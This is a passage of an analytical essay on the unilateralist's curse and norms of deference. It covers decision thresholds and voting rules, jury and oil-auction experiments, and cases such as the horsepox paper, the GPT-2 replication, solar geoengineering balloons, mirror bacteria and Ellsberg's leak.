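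The five actors with the best threshold, in contrast, did better than one actor alone, because their estimates came in degrees and each acted only when her estimate was unusually high. A scientist with a yes-or-no signal can't tell a strong case from a weak one, so she can act less often only by leaving some decisions to chance. It would be odd to roll dice over whether to publish a dangerous paper, and in most real cases a scientist wouldn't need to. She could act on only the most convincing seventh or so of the favourable impressions she might have had.

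(The post uses equal costs only for this example. Its general formula has a term for unequal ones, and the probabilities change if one mistake is worse than the other.)

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, had already examined how stable such solutions are. He considered actors who have the same goals, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and can't communicate. Because they are identical, they all choose the same strategy. He proved that the best strategy they can share is also a Nash equilibrium, so no single actor can improve the outcome by departing from it.

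If the strategy involves chance, however, she can't make the expected outcome worse by departing from it either. One of the 15 scientists could decide to publish whenever her signal was favourable, and as long as the other 14 kept to 14.5%, the expected result would be the same. If all 15 did this, they would again publish the harmful paper 98.7% of the time. A concern for consequences therefore gives each of them no particular reason to stick to the strategy, although the result depends heavily on whether they all do.

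Armstrong also notes that the actors could plausibly do better if someone could assign them different roles. For example, if the 15 scientists agreed beforehand that only one of them would decide, they would be wrong 25% of the time instead of 30%, even though they would be ignoring the other 14 scientists' evidence.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people can follow the second route, because humans only roughly approximate ideal reasoners and the value of a real initiative seldom comes as a single number that one can adjust. Even in simple auctions, bidders in experiments don't correct enough. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports that in a 1994 experiment designed to produce the winner's curse, the average bid was 3.78, whereas fully rational players would have bid about 3.00.

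An actor who can't do the calculation can still adjust in the right direction. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* suggests that someone who can't consult anyone should demand more confidence than usual that an initiative is good and a higher estimate of its value, and should take fewer risks. The post concedes that this gives little guidance on how large the adjustments should be, so it recommends thinking about the decisive case.

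### Deferring without agreeing

Moral deference requires less change to an actor's reasoning, because she can go on believing that the initiative is a good idea as long as she lets the group or an institution decide whether to undertake it. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group also benefits, because if everyone revised her opinion to match her colleagues' before a vote, the votes would no longer be independent and counting them would provide less information.

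Many rules would lift the curse if everyone followed them, including some silly ones. In one of the article's examples, the tallest person able to undertake the initiative decides according to her own estimate, and everyone else does nothing. If tall people are no more biased towards action than anyone else, the group won't be either. But the rule offers no protection if the tallest person is a poor judge, and people are very unlikely to accept it. A rule can lift the curse and still leave the group making many mistakes, as long as the group errs towards inaction as often as towards action.

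Bostrom and colleagues compare several rules for five actors, under the same assumptions as for the thresholds. They plot how each rule performs for initiatives of different values. Averaging over all those values gives these results, in the same units as V:

| Rule | Average payoff per initiative |
|---|---|
| Each actor is naive | 0.21 |
| The tallest decides | 0.28 |
| Each uses the best threshold | 0.33 |
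| A majority vote | 0.35 |
| All information is pooled | 0.36 |
| Perfect knowledge of V | 0.40 |

Naive actors get only about half the payoff they would get with perfect knowledge. Letting the tallest actor decide produces the same payoff as having only one actor, since only one actor's judgment counts. A majority vote does almost as well as pooling everything the actors know, even though it ignores how strongly each of them favours or opposes the initiative. The threshold and the vote differ so little in payoff that careful reasoners might skip the vote if holding one were burdensome. People who can't calculate the threshold can get a similar result much more easily by voting.

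The article then discusses three more realistic rules. Under the first, actors defer to existing institutions, such as laws or customs, if the curse would disappear when everyone did so. Laws often give a decision to an elected body or to someone with special authority. Informal arrangements can work as well. In the early 2000s, some people thought two published studies could help in developing biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for information that is especially easy to misuse, and to take outside advice on whether to publish them. The agreement had no legal force. The working paper adds that journals used the procedure again when researchers showed how to make bird flu spread through the air between ferrets.

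This rule is relatively easy to promote because people already accept many of the institutions it relies on. Armstrong is optimistic about what they can do. He finds it very unlikely that a single city would start a major geoengineering project over the objections of the rest of the world. More likely, countries would negotiate at tedious length, as they have over pollution, until all the powerful ones at least grudgingly accepted the result. They would have to exchange information and estimates to do this, so the negotiations would also accomplish much of what the first route requires.

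Where no international law applies, though, deferring to national law only moves the problem from scientists to governments. Even if scientists in each country obeyed their own government, the initiative would go ahead in whichever country had the most optimistic government. Existing procedures can also be biased.

When no suitable institution exists, the actors can create a procedure for the purpose. In the article's example, a large group of American microbiologists agreed in mid-1974 to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing the research.

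The microbiologists could postpone the decision, so they did not have to choose between a permanent ban and letting each laboratory do as it liked. The delay lasted less than a year, each of them lost little by waiting, and they belonged to one profession whose members could find each other. A similar pause would be harder to arrange among rival governments, or where waiting was itself dangerous. Any laboratory could still have resumed the experiments in secret, so the moratorium worked only because people kept to it.

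The microbiologists proceeded by consensus, but a group can also vote. Under Bostrom and colleagues' second rule, actors should promote a majority vote among those capable of undertaking the initiative. If the vote takes place, they should defer to the result and encourage others to do the same. A majority vote in effect follows the median estimate, so one wildly optimistic member can't decide the result alone.

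Voting also removes the need for difficult reasoning about the case in which one's choice is decisive. When 15 scientists vote, one scientist's vote matters only if the other 14 are split seven to seven. Their signals then cancel out, so she can vote according to her own. When each scientist could act alone, her choice mattered only if all the others had refused, so her own signal was a poor guide to what she should do.

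The third rule applies when actors can't communicate. An actor should undertake the initiative only if she judges that a majority of those able to undertake it would vote for it. If she predicts the others' views accurately, the result is the same as a vote. Bostrom and colleagues expect the rule to help somewhat even when predictions are inaccurate, because it will restrain the most optimistic actors "provided that these agents realize they are at the optimistic end".

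The principle's effect depends mostly on that proviso. In the model, an actor's own estimate is her only evidence about the initiative, and so her only evidence about what the others think. If it is positive, her best guess is that most of their estimates are positive too, so she will imagine a vote in favour and go ahead as a naive actor would. Imagining a vote restrains her only if she knows something more about the others, perhaps because she has heard them speak on similar questions or can see that they have had the same opportunity and not taken it. The scientist who revealed the HIV variant presumably knew this kind of thing, since he worked with the colleagues who thought publication too risky.

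Bostrom and colleagues expect the best norm to combine these rules, with actors deferring to institutions, voting or imagining a vote depending on which institutions already exist and how difficult it is to communicate. They also accept that another voting procedure might be better than majority voting, which has well-known problems.

### Who gets a vote?

Both the real and the imagined vote are limited to people capable of undertaking the initiative. The main attraction of this electorate is that it is often fairly easy to say who belongs to it. Bostrom and colleagues set out several objections and leave them unresolved.

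The people able to act may be a tiny fraction of those affected. Suppose only three people could undertake an initiative and two favour it, but almost all of the millions it would affect think it would do more harm than good. It seems morally preferable to count the views of everyone affected. Alternatively, the electorate might include everyone competent to judge the initiative, whether or not they could carry it out or would be affected by it.

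These proposals have different justifications. The case for including competent outsiders is that more independent judgements make the verdict more reliable, which is also why the curse gives us a reason to vote at all. The case for including everyone affected is partly that they improve the verdict too, since people often know best how something will affect them. But it also appeals to their right to a say, which would hold even if their votes made the verdict no more accurate. That right needs a separate argument, because the mathematics of the curse doesn't support it.

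A further objection is that the group of capable actors may be self-selected. Some people are unable to undertake an initiative only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never developed the means. If a hundred countries considered a geoengineering programme and only the five that liked the idea built the aircraft for it, a vote among countries able to proceed would be five to nil in favour, whatever the programme's merits. The vote would exclude the other ninety-five, even though they had already expressed their opinion by not building the aircraft.

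Including outsiders creates a separate problem when the initiative is to release dangerous knowledge. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues consider a few HIV experts who know how to make the virus spread through the air. Outsiders can't properly assess whether to publish the method without knowing what it is, and telling them would amount to publishing it. If the vote is only imagined, the experts may be able to avoid this problem by asking how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret but were deciding what to do in the actual world, where few people know it.

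There are also reasons to exclude some people who can act. Suppose five countries are each capable of geoengineering, and four of them agree to abide by a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote but intends to geoengineer whatever the result. The four give up some of their freedom to decide, and it seems unfair to let the fifth influence them without doing the same. Excluding it might also encourage countries to abide by such votes in future.

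However, the excluded fifth country will still start the programme if it thinks well of it, even if the other four all vote against it. The four countries' restraint prevents some mistakes, because fewer countries might then act on an overestimate, but it can't guarantee that the majority's judgement prevails. The level of restraint that the principle of conformity prescribes is based on everyone complying, and the principle gives little guidance on what the four should do when one country won't.

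The verdict can depend on who votes. An official who wants to leak secret documents might lose a vote among colleagues with the same security clearance and win one among the public.

### What kind of norm is it?

An actor might accept all of this as sound advice and still wonder whether ignoring it is morally wrong. Bostrom and colleagues say that moral deference doesn't depend on any particular moral theory, but that the status of its rules will differ between theories.

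Rule consequentialists judge an act right or wrong by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best expected consequences. On this view, a norm of deference could be a genuine moral principle. If people generally accepted a rule of acting on their own estimates, the curse would produce too many harmful initiatives, and most people would be unable to apply a rule that told them to correct those estimates for the case in which their own choice is decisive. The best set of rules therefore plausibly includes something simpler, such as deferring to a law or a vote.

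On other theories, the norm helps people do what they already have reason to do. Many consequentialists and deontologists (who think that some acts are wrong whatever their results) could agree that people have moral reason to undertake an initiative if and only if it contributes to the common good. Someone in a unilateralist situation is likely to misjudge whether an initiative does so, and will act on that reason more reliably by deferring. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of legal authority. For Raz, a person normally has authority over someone who will probably follow the reasons that apply to him better by obeying that person than by trying to work them out himself.

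The theories have different implications when someone breaks the norm and the initiative turns out well. For a rule consequentialist, she has still acted wrongly because she broke the rule that determines what is right. If the norm is only a guide, she ignored good advice but happened to do what she had most reason to do, so she can be criticised for taking the risk but not for the result. Treating the norm as a guide also leaves more room for exceptions. On Raz's account, someone with strong evidence that she can judge the case better than the group no longer has the usual reason to defer to it, though every overconfident member of the group will believe that she has such evidence.

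## What do experiments and real cases show?

The risk calculations for naive actors assume that people take their own estimates at face value. Economists have tested that assumption mostly in juries and auctions where, as in the unilateralist's curse, a person's choice matters only in situations that reveal something about what others think.

### Jurors who can block a verdict

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jury theory in the laboratory. Participants voted in groups of three or six on which of two jars they had been shown a ball from. One jar stood for a guilty defendant and the other for an innocent one. Before voting, each participant saw one ball, whose colour indicated the correct jar 70% of the time.

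This is a spoiler case when conviction requires unanimity. A naive juror votes according to her ball, but a juror who considers that her vote matters only if all the others vote to convict will sometimes vote against it. With signals this accurate, a juror whose ball suggests innocence should in theory still vote to convict 31% of the time in a jury of three and 65% of the time in a jury of six.

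Under the unanimity rule, between a third and a half of the participants whose ball suggested innocence voted to convict anyway. This is encouraging, because nobody had told them to correct for anything. But Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. Both the individual votes and the verdicts fit a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes.

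Small departures from the theory matter a lot because a conviction needs every vote. Suppose a jury has six members, and those whose ball suggests guilt always vote to convict. If the others vote to convict 65% of the time, the jury will convict an innocent defendant about 19% of the time. If they do so only 50% of the time, that figure falls below 8%, but the jury will also acquit 62% of guilty defendants instead of 49%. Fully naive jurors, who always vote as their own ball suggests, would acquit 88% of them. So even a correction that falls well short of the ideal can remove much of the bias towards blocking.

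The jurors had an easier task than most people in a unilateralist situation because they knew how reliable the signals were, knew exactly how many others were voting, and could play the game repeatedly.

### Oil companies that learned to bid low

Bidders in laboratory auctions typically pay too much, as the 1994 results in the previous section illustrate. Companies that bid regularly as part of their business seem to do better.

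Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, studied 1,260 tracts of seabed off Texas and Louisiana where companies bid for drilling rights between 1954 and 1970. The companies could pay for seismic surveys before bidding but could not drill, so they had similar amounts of information and often interpreted it differently. The highest sealed bid usually won. Hendricks and colleagues used production records up to 1991 to estimate what each tract had been worth, after drilling costs and royalties, and compared this with the bids.

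On average, the highest bid was $6.2 million in 1982 dollars and the tract was worth $10.5 million. Some of the difference went to surveys and engineers, including for tracts the companies lost. Still, the gap suggests that bidders had noticed the winner's curse.

Hendricks and colleagues measured the winner's curse by comparing the average value of all the tracts on which large companies bid a given amount with the average value of those they won at that price. Winning lowered a tract's expected value by an average of $2.73 million where no more than six large bidders were likely to be interested, and by $6.13 million where more than six were. The companies seem to have anticipated this. On the more competitive tracts, the large bidders typically offered about a third of what a tract would be worth on average if they won it. Hendricks and colleagues also tested a model in which companies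 ignore the fact that winning lowers a tract's expected value, and rejected it based on the data.

The last of these sales took place in December 1970, a few months before Capen, Clapp and Campbell published their account of the winner's curse. So companies can apparently learn to allow for a selection effect before anyone has named it.

The oil companies did not all learn equally well. Texaco, for example, bid more than the average value of the tracts it bid on, even before any allowance for the effect of winning. On the less competitive tracts, companies that made high bids also seem to have overestimated the value of the oil, though this is less certain because they may have known things about the tracts that are not in the data.

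The companies in these auctions faced a problem much like the unilateralist's. They employed scouts to watch which areas rivals were surveying, but they couldn't see which tracts those rivals had examined and rejected. Some even paid for surveys of tracts they didn't want, to mislead the others. Bidders still allowed for refusals they couldn't observe, presumably because they knew roughly how many competitors they had and could see how past purchases had turned out. Someone who acts alone on everyone's behalf rarely gets that kind of feedback.

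### The free driver

In 2015 the economist Martin Weitzman described how solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight, may be cheap enough for one country to pay for alone. The country that wants the most cooling could then impose it on everyone, a problem he called free driving. Most discussions of climate policy are instead about free riding, where each country leaves the expensive work of cutting emissions to others.

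Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested this idea with 144 students at the University of Bologna. The students worked in pairs, each acting as a country, though the instructions never mentioned the climate. Each pair chose how many units of something to produce and lost 4 points for each one, and everyone in the group experienced the same combined total. A pair's ideal total was 2, 6 or 10 units, and it lost another 10 points for every unit by which the group's total differed from its ideal. Groups of six pairs, two with each ideal, played for 15 rounds.

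The best total for the group was 6, but the two pairs that wanted 10 had an incentive to keep producing until the total reached 10. The average total was 9.8, and those two pairs produced 86% of it. They also earned about 65% more than the pairs that wanted only 2.

Abatayo and colleagues also allowed pairs in half the groups to produce negative units, which cancelled units produced by others. These represent counter-geoengineering, such as releasing particles that warm the planet. In theory, this option should bring the total down to 6, though the pairs would waste effort working against each other.

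| | Average total produced | Predicted share of the best possible earnings | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome for the group | 6 | 100% | – |
| Production only | 9.8 | 87% | 82% |
| Production and reversal | 5.97 | 67% | 34% |

When groups could reverse production, their average total was almost perfect, but they earned less than half as much as groups that could only produce. The total varied widely from round to round: it was zero or below about 23% of the time, at least 15 about 16% of the time, and exactly 6 only 4.4% of the time. These swings reduced earnings more than pairs undoing each other's work did. They did much less damage in groups of only two pairs, so the losses came largely from several decision makers trying to anticipate one another. For the unilateralist's curse, this suggests that giving others the power to reverse an action can be a poor substitute for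 deciding together beforehand.

Still, the experiment is only indirect evidence about the curse. All the payoffs were public and every outcome was certain, so nobody could overestimate the value of producing. The pairs that wanted 10 units were right about what was good for them, so they had no errors to correct by discounting their estimates, which is a recommended response to the curse.

A vote would have helped, however, because each pair preferred totals closer to its ideal, and the median ideal, 6, was also the best total for the group. So voting, which is one way to comply with the principle of conformity, also works against free driving, although correcting one's own estimate does not. The pairs couldn't vote because they had no way to communicate with each other. Abatayo and colleagues expect that communication would improve the results.

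A direct test of the curse would give each member of a group a private, imperfect estimate of something that affects them all equally, let any one member go ahead on everyone's behalf, and compare groups of different sizes. No such experiment appears to have been published. The jury study comes closest, but its participants could only block a decision. We therefore don't know how much ordinary people correct their estimates when they could start something alone, or how they do so when it can happen only once.

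### The horsepox paper

Real cases lack the controls of an experiment, and nobody can observe the true value of the initiative. Researchers can still ask who could act, who objected, what they decided, what happened afterwards, and whether something simpler than the curse explains the event.

In January 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans published a paper in *PLOS ONE* reporting that they had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not a serious danger to people, but it is related to smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. The team said it wanted to develop a safer vaccine. Critics feared that the work would also make it easier for someone to recreate smallpox.

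Several laboratories presumably had the skills to do the same. No one knows how many considered it and decided against it, so we can't be confident that this was a case of the curse. The objections to publication are better documented. Evans described the work to a World Health Organization advisory committee in 2016, and after journalists reported it in 2017, several biosecurity experts publicly questioned whether the benefits justified the risk. Two other journals rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* published it after the journal's own committee on research that could be misused concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks.

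Gregory Lewis, a researcher on catastrophic biological risks, asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that February whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. The curse fits the paper's publication better than the research itself.

Scientists can submit a rejected paper to another journal, so scientific publishing closely resembles the polyarchy that Sah and Stiglitz described, in which only one unit has to approve. Even here the evidence is imperfect. Journals reject papers for many reasons, including that editors do not find them interesting enough, so two rejections do not show that two sets of editors thought publication too dangerous.

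Self-interest is a serious rival explanation for the research. Lederman ran Tonix, the company that financed it and hoped to sell the vaccine. Regulation was also weak, because American policy on research open to misuse covered a short list of pathogens that did not include horsepox, and the laboratory was in Canada. But the dispute was largely factual. Evans thought he had demonstrated something experts already knew to be possible and governments needed to confront, while his critics thought the demonstration added to the danger. Whatever his motives, a scientist in his position has some reason to lower his estimate of the work's value when many informed people disagree.

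There is no public evidence that anyone has misused the paper in the eight years since it was published. That is reassuring about ordinary risks, but it doesn't settle who was right about publishing it, because we would expect much the same record even if publication had added, say, a 1% chance of catastrophe over several decades.

### The GPT-2 replication

The second case, by contrast, began with restraint. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write fairly convincing paragraphs of text. It published only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to produce spam or misleading news. Many researchers thought the company was exaggerating the danger.

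Anyone with enough skill and computing power could try to build an equivalent of GPT-2. That June Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced that he had built one and planned to release it within weeks. He believed that openness would help people prepare for such programs. People at OpenAI and elsewhere asked to talk with him, and he changed his mind. In his essay *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he explained that he still did not think GPT-2 especially dangerous, but he expected someone to eventually build a program that was, and he didn't want to undermine the habit of caution before then.

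Leahy's decision is a good example of moral deference. He shared his reasoning, listened to objections, and held back without adopting the objectors' opinion of the program. He was persuaded mainly by the value of setting a precedent, which would have been a reason for restraint even if only he could have built the program. He doesn't seem to have treated being the one about to act as evidence that his estimate was too high.

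Leahy's restraint made little difference to what the public could obtain. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own replication, arguing that others could easily do the same. Leahy had by then acknowledged that his version was weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and released the full program in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

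The sequence has the structure of the curse, since one person's refusal could not prevent another's release. But it is doubtful that the release was a mistake. If GPT-2 did little harm, then OpenAI probably overestimated the danger at first, and the error was corrected because several people were willing to act independently, which is the benefit a polyarchy offers for good initiatives. A majority vote might not have gone against release either, since many researchers had criticised OpenAI for withholding the program, but the result would have depended as much on who voted as on the voting rule.

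A year later Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a group that built and released open language models. So he did not think every such release was too risky. His decision in 2019 shows that a person can defer in one case without giving up his general view.

### Balloons and companies

At first, private solar geoengineering seems to match the article's story of the twentieth nation. In 2022 Luke Iseman released two balloons carrying a small amount of sulphur dioxide in Baja California, Mexico, without seeking scientific or official approval. His company, Make Sunsets, later sold "cooling credits" to fund more releases. He told *MIT Technology Review* that he thought it would be wrong not to act, given the threat of climate change.

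Many climate scientists objected, including some who favoured research on solar geoengineering. In January 2023 the Mexican government said it would ban such experiments, complaining that no one had given notice or obtained local communities' consent. The company moved its launches to the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about them in April 2025.

Researchers at Harvard University, by contrast, called off a balloon flight planned for northern Sweden in 2021 after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region. The flight was initially meant only to test equipment. They abandoned the whole experiment in 2024. The people most willing to defer had stopped while less willing ones carried on, which leaves a field to its least cautious members. This is a version of the selection effect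 behind the curse.

The curse explains less of the case than this comparison suggests. Make Sunsets released far too little sulphur dioxide to change the global temperature, so its balloon launches were not the kind of initiative described in the original article. Any harm they did was probably to public trust in more careful research. Iseman also stood to make money by selling credits. The dispute was partly about consent and who has the right to decide, so better estimates of the cooling effect would not have settled it. The simplest explanation for why he could go ahead is the lack of clear rules.

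A better-funded company, Stardust Solutions, has been developing reflective particles and equipment to spread them. In October 2025 it announced that it had raised $60 million. Its founders say they will not deploy the technology unless governments ask them to. If they keep to this, cooling the planet will also require a government's request, but the founders' optimism will still determine whether the option exists. A single government could then want to use it and might be the free driver in Weitzman's problem.

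### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* warned that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies. They wrote that nobody should create one, and funders should not support attempts to do so, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe.

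The objectors included the people who could eventually have made a mirror bacterium. Kate Adamala, one of the lead authors, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. The group estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so no laboratory could yet decide the matter for everyone by making one.

The curse therefore has no act to explain, and the case is evidence about prevention. It resembles the pause on recombinant DNA research before Asilomar, except that the scientists in this case spoke up much earlier. Discussion seems to have changed the minds of some people who were optimistic at first.

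The scientists also gave up unusually little by holding back. No one was close to selling a mirror bacterium, and their proposal left researchers free to make mirror-image molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs. Differences in values were small too, since hardly anyone would want the organism if it were as dangerous as the scientists feared. This case gives little reason to expect similar agreement where a finished product would be very valuable or a rival might gain a military advantage.

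Publishing the warning was itself a step that any member of the group could have taken alone. It alerted potential critics and funders to the danger, but also people with bad intentions. The group at least worked through the evidence together before going public, and released a long technical report that other scientists could check. If one member had instead announced the idea after a disagreement, the announcement would have looked much more like the leak of the HIV variant in the original article.

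### How much do institutions already manage?

Armstrong's view that institutions already do much to limit the curse resembles an argument associated with Edmund Burke, that a society's traditions and institutions embody a collective wisdom about how to live. Armstrong relies only on the more modest point that institutions adapt to problems they have faced before. Courts, markets, politics and universities can even make good use of people's biases by setting opposing biases against each other. For example, a lawyer who overrates her client's case does little harm if the other side has a lawyer too. Armstrong makes exceptions for very unlikely catastrophes, weakly regulated fields and new technologies.

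Each of the four cases falls into at least one of these categories. This supports his list only weakly, since people remember and discuss these cases partly because they looked like failures of ordinary oversight. A random sample of scientific decisions would be a fairer test, and it might include many in which a reviewer or regulator quietly stopped a bad idea.

The horsepox paper gives more specific support, since institutions were present at several points and the paper passed a review designed for such research. Armstrong had warned in 2016 that the usual safeguards of science were built for standard problems and that nobody had reason to think they were well calibrated for extreme ones. An institution may therefore remove the need for individual caution in standard cases but provide false comfort in extreme ones. A scientist who defers to an approving committee has complied with the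 letter of the principle of conformity, but the approval should not reassure her much if she could have predicted it.

Armstrong's view of company size works less well. He thinks that large technology companies need to be especially careful, partly because their products may become too popular to regulate afterwards. He thinks smaller companies have less need to worry, since governments are more likely to be able to rein them in. Make Sunsets roughly fits this description. Mexico reacted within weeks of the first widespread press reports, and a few grams of sulphur dioxide did no lasting damage to the climate. But in 2019 the large company held back, and two graduates were the first to release a full-sized replication. Nobody could have recalled it from the people who had downloaded it. For information, and for anything else that copies itself, the size of the actor matters much less than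 whether anyone can undo the action.

Armstrong allows for this elsewhere in his argument, where he says that a new technology poses little risk if people can easily and quickly control any problem that appears. Problems caused by mirror bacteria would be far from easy or quick to control. Mirror bacteria also show a limit of relying on institutions that learn from experience, because the scientists writing in *Science* wanted rules before there was any experience to learn from.

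## Would the norm have silenced dissidents who were right?

Most of the people in the cases so far may have acted too readily, but history also has people who went ahead against the judgement of nearly everyone around them and whom we now admire for it. Bostrom and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own principle of conformity. They say that if we "backtest" the principle by asking what would have happened had everyone always followed it, it is not at all clear that the world would have been better off. Much of what we now call progress began with mavericks and dissidents whom existing institutions tried to suppress.

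Bostrom and colleagues write in their 2013 working paper that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth moves round the Sun. They call this implication embarrassing for their argument. The 2016 article does not discuss Galileo, and there were grounds for leaving him out. In a note to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues had already doubted that he was in a unilateralist situation, because it is unclear that many other people could have done what he did, or that everyone involved cared only about the common good. But the article keeps a second example, Daniel Ellsberg, whose case is harder to dismiss.

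### Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, commissioned a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam. According to Kobrick (2019), in *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts*, it ran to 47 volumes, and the Defense Department made only fifteen copies. Ellsberg had worked on the study and had a set in his safe at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He gave most of it to *The New York Times*, which began publishing extracts in June 1971. When a court stopped the *Times*, *The Washington Post* and then other newspapers published extracts instead. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they could continue.

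Bostrom and colleagues presume that most people with access to the Pentagon Papers did not think leaking them would serve the common good. If Ellsberg had decided by imagining a vote among everyone able to leak them, he would have had to keep quiet.

They give no evidence for this presumption, but Gelb, who directed the study, provides some. In *Interview I*, an oral history for the Lyndon B. Johnson Library, Gelb (1984) said that he opposed publication on principle at the time. In a 2018 interview, On the Media's *What The Press Missed About the Pentagon Papers*, he added that he had feared readers would mistake the papers for a definitive history and conclude that officials had simply lied, when he thought most of them had believed in the war. Up to 36 people worked on the study at one time, so one opinion doesn't establish how a vote would have gone. But Gelb had come to doubt the war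 himself, and if even the doubters opposed the leak, Ellsberg would probably have lost the vote.

A vote that included the public might have gone the other way. Gallup (2021) republished a poll from late June 1971 in which 57% of American adults had heard of the articles. Of those, 58% thought the newspapers had done the right thing and 29% the wrong thing. Supporters therefore made up only a third of all adults, though they outnumbered opponents two to one. Respondents were also judging the articles after publication, whereas Ellsberg would have had to guess their opinion beforehand.

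His guess would have depended on how he put the question. *The Polls* (1971), an article in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, summarises surveys by the Harris organisation from that summer. In one, 70% agreed that newspapers shouldn't publish such documents if there was any doubt about national security. Yet 58% agreed that people must hear the truth about how the country got into the war, even from top-secret documents, as long as these didn't concern the current situation.

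Bostrom and colleagues suggest that widening the electorate may let them avoid the conclusion that Ellsberg should have stayed silent. This requires a reason for the wider electorate other than that it gives the answer we like. Here the reason is that the Pentagon Papers described the conduct of the officials who would otherwise be the only voters, and people are poor judges of whether the public should learn what they have done. The working paper raises a related worry that the principle could help already powerful groups coordinate and gain more power, as it would if only insiders could decide whether to expose insiders.

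Ellsberg was less clearly right than the objection assumes. Gelb later concluded that the leak had not endangered lives or intelligence sources, but he thought that handing over documents wholesale was against the national interest. He also doubted that the leak had turned the public against the war. Kobrick reprints an opposing assessment of the harm by Elbridge Durbrow, a former ambassador to South Vietnam, who said the papers exposed code names of continuing projects and that four or five allied governments had formally protested. Much of the case for the leak rests on the public's right to know, a question that even a perfect forecast of the leak's effects would not have settled.

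Ellsberg was also cautious about leaking. He held back the volumes on peace negotiations because he thought they should stay confidential, and he spent years trying to go through the executive branch and then Congress, as a norm of deferring to institutions would recommend. In a 2013 radio interview, reported in WFDD's *Pentagon Papers Leaker Daniel Ellsberg Praises Snowden, Manning*, he said this had been the wrong approach. By his account, more than 10,000 Americans and probably more than a million Vietnamese died in the meantime. We can't know how many of them an earlier leak would have saved, but he was right that waiting did harm.

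### A norm on top of other pressures

David Hornbein put the objection more strongly in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, published on LessWrong in April 2020. He argues that many things already hold people back from acting alone. They conform by reflex, they are loyal to their friends and their side, and societies punish dissenters with anything from execution to the loss of a promotion. Above all, better ways of doing things are hard to find. An indiscriminate principle of conformity would hold people back further.

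The model of the curse shows how much damage the principle could do when actors are already afraid to act. Suppose fear of punishment makes each of five actors hold back unless she estimates an initiative's value at more than 1.13. That is the best threshold for a group of that size, so the group has no excess of initiatives to correct. If each actor then doubles her threshold to 2.26 out of respect for the principle, the chance that someone undertakes an initiative worth −1 falls from about 8% to 0.3%, but the chance that the group misses one worth +1 rises from about 5% to 58%.

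The economist Zach Freitas-Groff suggests that the same thing could happen without punishment. In *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, he suggests that people's ordinary tendency to conform may already lead them, unknowingly, to roughly the right amount of restraint. Someone who then also followed the principle deliberately would be too restrained.

Bostrom and colleagues largely accept this. They say that complying with the principle would worsen an existing bias against acting alone, and that the case for complying is decisive only where the curse is stronger than that bias. In the working paper, they compare the danger to putting a new boot on the left foot while keeping an old moccasin on the right.

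Unlike fear and conformity, however, the difficulty of finding improvements doesn't make people too timid. It limits how many people have anything to undertake. If anything, it supports caution, because when good ideas are hard to find, most untried ideas are bad.

Hornbein also thinks that in areas needing special caution, such as weapons technology, people already understand the harms and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. But well-informed scientists disagreed about how dangerous it was to publish the horsepox paper, which suggests otherwise. He is more persuasive when he asks advocates of restraint to argue from specific harms, because the curse gives an actor a reason to doubt her estimate but doesn't show what might go wrong.

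### Which of the admired dissidents were unilateralists?

Besides Ellsberg and Galileo, Hornbein names four people whose independent action did good: Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. He doesn't examine whether the principle of conformity would have applied to them, and it doesn't fit most of their cases well.

In 1847, Semmelweis had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply. The trial was confined to his own clinic, which could see the results within months and stop if they were bad. He could not impose the practice on other hospitals, which were slow to adopt it and in many cases ignored him.

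Schindler protected Jewish workers from the Nazis, and Tubman led enslaved people in the United States to freedom. Many of the people they defied gave the victims' lives little or no weight. Their opponents were not fellow altruists with a lower estimate of the same common good, so their opposition was no evidence that rescue was a mistake. A norm of deferring to law would still have done terrible harm if Schindler or Tubman had wrongly thought it applied to them. The norm's limits therefore matter as much as its content, and someone raised to respect her society's institutions may not see where those limits lie.

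Petrov is the most awkward of the four cases. In 1983, as the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre, he judged that a satellite alert of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and reported it as one. The judgement was his to make, and no group of equals had each considered it and decided the other way. But if a warning had to pass through several officers, any of whom could stop it, his was arguably a spoiler case, and the principle would have made him readier to pass it on. The gravity of a mistaken nuclear launch favours his choice, because it is a reason to tolerate a bias towards inaction. A norm specifically against irreversible steps would have supported him.

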